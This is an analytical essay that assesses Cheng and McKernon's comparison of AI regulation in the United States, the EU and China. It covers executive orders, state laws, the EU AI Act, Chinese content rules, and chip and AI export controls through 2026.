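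The last row of the table contradicts one of McKernon and Cheng's main claims, that chip export controls were "the only binding actions taken by the US". They report in their next section that the order told the Secretary of Commerce to require certain developers to share their safety test results. This requirement was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government demand information from industry. In January 2024, over three months before the structure post, the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used those powers to compel reports. Critics doubted that the statute authorized the requirement, but no court had overturned it by the time the order was revoked.

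The claim is only partly defensible. The best argument for it is that the duty had little practical effect, because probably no existing model had reached the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But the duty also covered companies that were developing such a model or intended to, so it could apply before any model crossed the threshold. The first model to cross it was probably Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, four weeks after President Trump revoked the order. Most of its training had probably taken place while the order was in force. It would have been more accurate to say that export controls were the only binding federal rules on AI with a large effect at the time, leaving aside older laws that also apply to AI.

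### Revocation, state laws and Congress

Cheng and McKernon's most accurate observation about the United States was that a later president could easily reverse an executive order. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and three days later told agencies to review what they had done under it. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 requiring quarterly reports from developers, but never completed it.

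The EU's experience since then suggests that legislation is harder to change than an executive order but far from permanent. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it less than eight months later. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but left most of the Act in place, whereas the US president revoked the entire American order by signing one document.

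The reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations survives in California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Developers that train models above the threshold must report serious safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage such risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

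The structural comparison has no place for state laws because it treats the United States as a single federal regulator. This was already becoming a problem on 17 May 2024, when Colorado's governor signed a broad law on AI in high-stakes decisions such as hiring and lending. The signing came ten days after the structure post and eleven days before the full report. Colorado later postponed the law, but it was a binding American rule that classified AI by use, much as the EU does.

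Trump has tried to stop the states from regulating AI separately. In Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers too burdensome. But a president can't override a state law by order. That takes a court ruling or a federal statute, so this order has the same basic weakness that Cheng and McKernon identified in Biden's.

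Congress had apparently not passed a general AI law by early December 2026. It had passed a narrower one, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

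## Where each government applies its rules, and what that shows about its aims

### Point of regulation

A government can regulate AI at several places in the supply chain, which runs from chips to models to finished services. Cheng and McKernon call the place it chooses the point of regulation. They say the choice depends on how much influence the government has there and how easily it can enforce a rule. In their examples, the United States mainly regulates the companies that make, distribute and export AI chips, while the EU regulates the companies that put AI on the market.

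McKernon and Cheng don't name a point of regulation for China, but Sheehan does. He writes that China has focused on algorithms to an unusual degree, and he thinks the registry reflects a belief that officials need to understand, and perhaps intervene in, individual algorithms. But providers must also disclose where their training data came from, and many requirements concern only what a system produces and leave the method to the developer.

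Cheng and McKernon also argue that the point at which a government regulates AI and the way it classifies AI are "interdependent decisions". They don't explain why, but one practical reason is that a rule can only classify AI by what the regulated company knows. A chip exporter knows how fast a chip is and who is buying it, but not whether somebody will eventually use it to screen job applicants. The company that sells a recruitment tool knows what the tool is for, so a law that classifies AI by use has to apply to sellers or users.

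The link is fairly loose, though. The EU's compute threshold and the one in Biden's executive order both applied to model developers, not chip makers. The chip controls classify hardware rather than AI systems, based on its processing power, performance density (roughly, processing power per unit of chip area) and destination. Cheng and McKernon treat the chip controls and the reporting thresholds as one American focus on compute, but the thresholds were meant to help the government learn about powerful models under development, while the chip controls were meant to keep hardware away from China.

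### From rules to priorities

Cheng and McKernon use these choices to infer what each government cares about. They never set out the argument formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. What a government chooses to regulate shows its priorities.
2. The EU chose uses of AI that affect people's rights, China chose services that shape public opinion, and the United States chose chips.
3. So the EU puts citizens' rights first, China puts social control first, and the United States puts its rivalry with China first.

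Cheng and McKernon cite the EU's list of high-risk uses, which includes education, employment, migration and the courts. They also cite the EU's ban on social scoring and the right of any citizen to complain to an authority. They note that all three Chinese rules refer to "Core Socialist Values" and that the US chip export controls of October 2022 explicitly target China.

Cheng and McKernon's evidence on the EU is somewhat selective. They mention critical infrastructure when they first describe high-risk AI, but leave it out when they argue that the high-risk list is about rights. AI in medical devices and lifts can also be high-risk, mainly because a fault could injure someone. Safety is therefore a second major aim of the Act, and it isn't simply a matter of citizens' rights.

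### Legal powers and opportunity

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that where a government regulates shows its priorities. Governments can act only where they have the legal power, and they tend to act where it is easy. Cheng and McKernon themselves note that gridlock in Congress left the president to act alone, and that American companies have 95% of the high-end chip market, which makes chips easier for the US to control.

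The EU is also constrained, because it has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights. The AI Act therefore rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to support its internal market. A few provisions, such as those on facial recognition by the police, also rely on the EU's power to legislate on data protection. Even legislators who cared only about rights would have had to write most of the Act as a market law, so the Act's legal basis is poor evidence that the EU put the market first.

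The EU's institutions also had different aims. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024) write in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* that the Act began as product-safety law, and that the Parliament pushed for a fundamental rights agenda against pressure from the Commission. This probably understates the Commission's interest in rights, since its 2021 proposal already treated AI in hiring and policing as high-risk. But it was the Parliament that pressed for the right to complain, one of the provisions Cheng and McKernon cite as evidence of what the EU wanted.

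Congress had given the US president broad powers over exports but no comparable powers over AI products sold at home. Anyone who looks only at binding rules will therefore find export controls, whatever the president's priorities are. Biden's executive order also dealt with workers, consumers and civil rights, mostly through instructions to agencies.

The laws Congress did pass are better evidence for the American claim. Gridlock evidently mattered less when the subject was competition with China. In April 2024, two weeks before the structure post, Congress ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, points out that many other apps collect and sell personal data, and that Congress singled out TikTok because of its Chinese ownership. Congress had also passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022,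 with about $39 billion in incentives for making chips in America.

Opportunity is also a better explanation for why the United States regulated chips than for why it aimed the rules at China. A government that dominated the chip market could, for instance, have demanded safety tests from every large buyer. Whom a rule targets and what it requires are probably better guides to a government's aims than where in the supply chain it applies.

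### China's motives

Two months before the structure post, McKernon summarised Sheehan's account of China's motives. He listed three main purposes: to control information and keep society stable, to deal with AI's social and economic effects on people in China, and to help China become the world leader in AI. A lesser purpose was to lead in AI governance. The structure post includes only the first of these purposes.

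The omission leads to at least one mistake. Cheng and McKernon write that China appears to have given employment a low priority, but the 2021 provisions protect workers whose schedules or pay depend on an algorithm. Sheehan traces these protections to academics and journalists who had documented the conditions of food delivery workers. According to a later Carnegie Endowment paper (2024), mid-level officials, technologists and policy researchers at technology companies also helped shape the rules.

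The choice of documents also tends to make content control look like the aim of Chinese AI policy as a whole. Cheng and McKernon use the same three rules that Sheehan treats as most important, all of them led by the CAC, whose main job is to control online content. Sheehan deliberately left out China's 2021 privacy law, local rules on autonomous vehicles and policies to promote the AI industry.

Still, McKernon and Cheng's claim holds if it is read as ranking China's aims, with information control first. Sheehan calls information control the "overriding goal", though McKernon's summary omits that emphasis. The Carnegie paper also finds that worries about online content first prompted the rules on both recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis.

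More recent rules are harder to describe as social control. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Sarah Zhao writes that three Chinese measures of July 2026, on ethics, AI agents and human-like AI, share the principle that the technology should help people, not deceive or exploit them. The clearest example is the rules on AI companions, which set limits on emotional dependence.

### Bradford's three models

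Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, had already drawn a similar three-way contrast for digital regulation in general in *Digital Empires* (Bradford, 2024). She describes the European model as rights-driven, the Chinese as state-driven and the American as market-driven. Her accounts of the EU and China are close to Cheng and McKernon's. She qualifies the labels more carefully than they do, saying that each model contains elements of the others and that governments fall back on their own principles when they face hard trade-offs.

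Bradford differs from Cheng and McKernon mainly over the United States. She describes an American government that trusts markets, values free speech and innovation, and expects to intervene only for national security. In her account, the chip controls are an exception to the general American approach, while Cheng and McKernon see them as central to it. The two views are compatible if hers describes domestic policy and theirs describes policy towards China. Her view also suggests that the US lacks a general AI law partly because many American politicians don't want one, and not only because of gridlock.

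Huq doubts that the American model is market-driven. He cites decades of public funding for Silicon Valley and recent subsidies for chip factories, and argues that national interests explain digital regulation better than ideology does. He thinks Bradford exaggerates the contrast between the United States and Europe but accepts that China's approach is distinctive. He also notes that a claim about "central tendencies" is hard to test, because its defender can accept any counterexample as an exception. Cheng and McKernon's claims about priorities are hard to test for the same reason.

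### American chip controls in 2025 and 2026

If the United States puts rivalry with China first, its later decisions on chips should mostly have made it harder for China to get computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a long-term trend towards tighter controls since October 2022, though "in fits and starts". The main steps were:

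| Date | Step | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden's Commerce Department issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with controls on some models' weights (their trained parameters) | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires licences to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for that market | Tighter |
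| May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces that it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | The administration agrees to allow H20 sales again, in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell China the much more powerful H200, for a 25% share | Looser |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts remote access to chips and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule | Tighter |

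The November 2026 rule deals with a gap in the earlier controls, which let Chinese companies that couldn't import the best chips rent them in other countries' data centres. According to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), one supplier, the Singapore-based company Megaspeed, rents computing power to Chinese customers and has been suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

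Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. This shifts regulation from the chips' destination towards the data centre's customers. The rule also adds licence requirements for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion.

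"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals around 760 of them. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, those chips would need about a year for 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU presumes systemic risk. The rule therefore covers clusters far too small to train today's largest models in a reasonable time, which suggests that it is meant to limit Chinese computing power in general.

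But other decisions put trade first. In June 2026, the Commerce Department held off adding more than 100 Chinese companies to its list of restricted firms, according to the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre's weekly trade bulletin (2026). Newsday reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions linked to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

The department also barred foreign users from two AI models in June, and by early July it had revoked an export control order on Anthropic's core models, the Shenzhen bulletin reports. That order was probably the June ban. A ban on all foreign users fits a general concern about dangerous capabilities at least as well as it fits rivalry with China.

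The record only partly fits a policy of slowing China. The United States still withholds its most advanced chips, but it has treated access to the next tier as something it can trade for revenue or better relations. Officials defended the H20 sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That argument is also based on rivalry, so we can't use the claim that rivalry comes first to predict whether the controls will tighten or loosen.

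### How far China's rules look inward

Cheng and McKernon write that China's rules have an "inward focus", because they mainly govern Chinese companies that serve Chinese citizens. The generative AI measures largely support this, since they cover only services offered in mainland China. If a foreign service offered there breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked, but the measures don't cover what the company does elsewhere.

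China's rules have had effects abroad, as Sheehan predicted in 2023. He expected them to spread as the default settings of Chinese technology, including content controls on language models. Chinese models have since become more widely used in other countries because they are cheap and increasingly capable, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Many are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the downloadable version avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Within weeks, the American company Perplexity had retrained a copy to answer questions about them, so foreign developers can remove these defaults with some effort.

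China also controls exports of AI technology, and began doing so before the structure post was published. In August 2020 it restricted exports of technology for personalised recommendations, which gave the government a say in any sale of TikTok. On 16 October 2026, the ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the same export-control catalogue. The draft would ban exports of the core technology behind large models trained on sensitive national data and behind AI agents that serve national defence or core government work (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026).

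The draft would still leave most Chinese AI free to spread. AsiaOne reports that the draft covers running restricted models on servers abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simpler licences. Companies have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft came out. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a state-media account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

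The commerce ministry says the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes malicious software on its own. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country. But rivalry with the United States probably plays a part, since in July the authorities had reportedly discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

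Cheng and McKernon were therefore right about the three rules they examined, but not about Chinese AI policy as a whole. The CAC's rules focus on domestic activity because the CAC regulates online services in China, while the commerce ministry deals with exports. China also had less reason to guard its AI models in 2024, before they became popular abroad.
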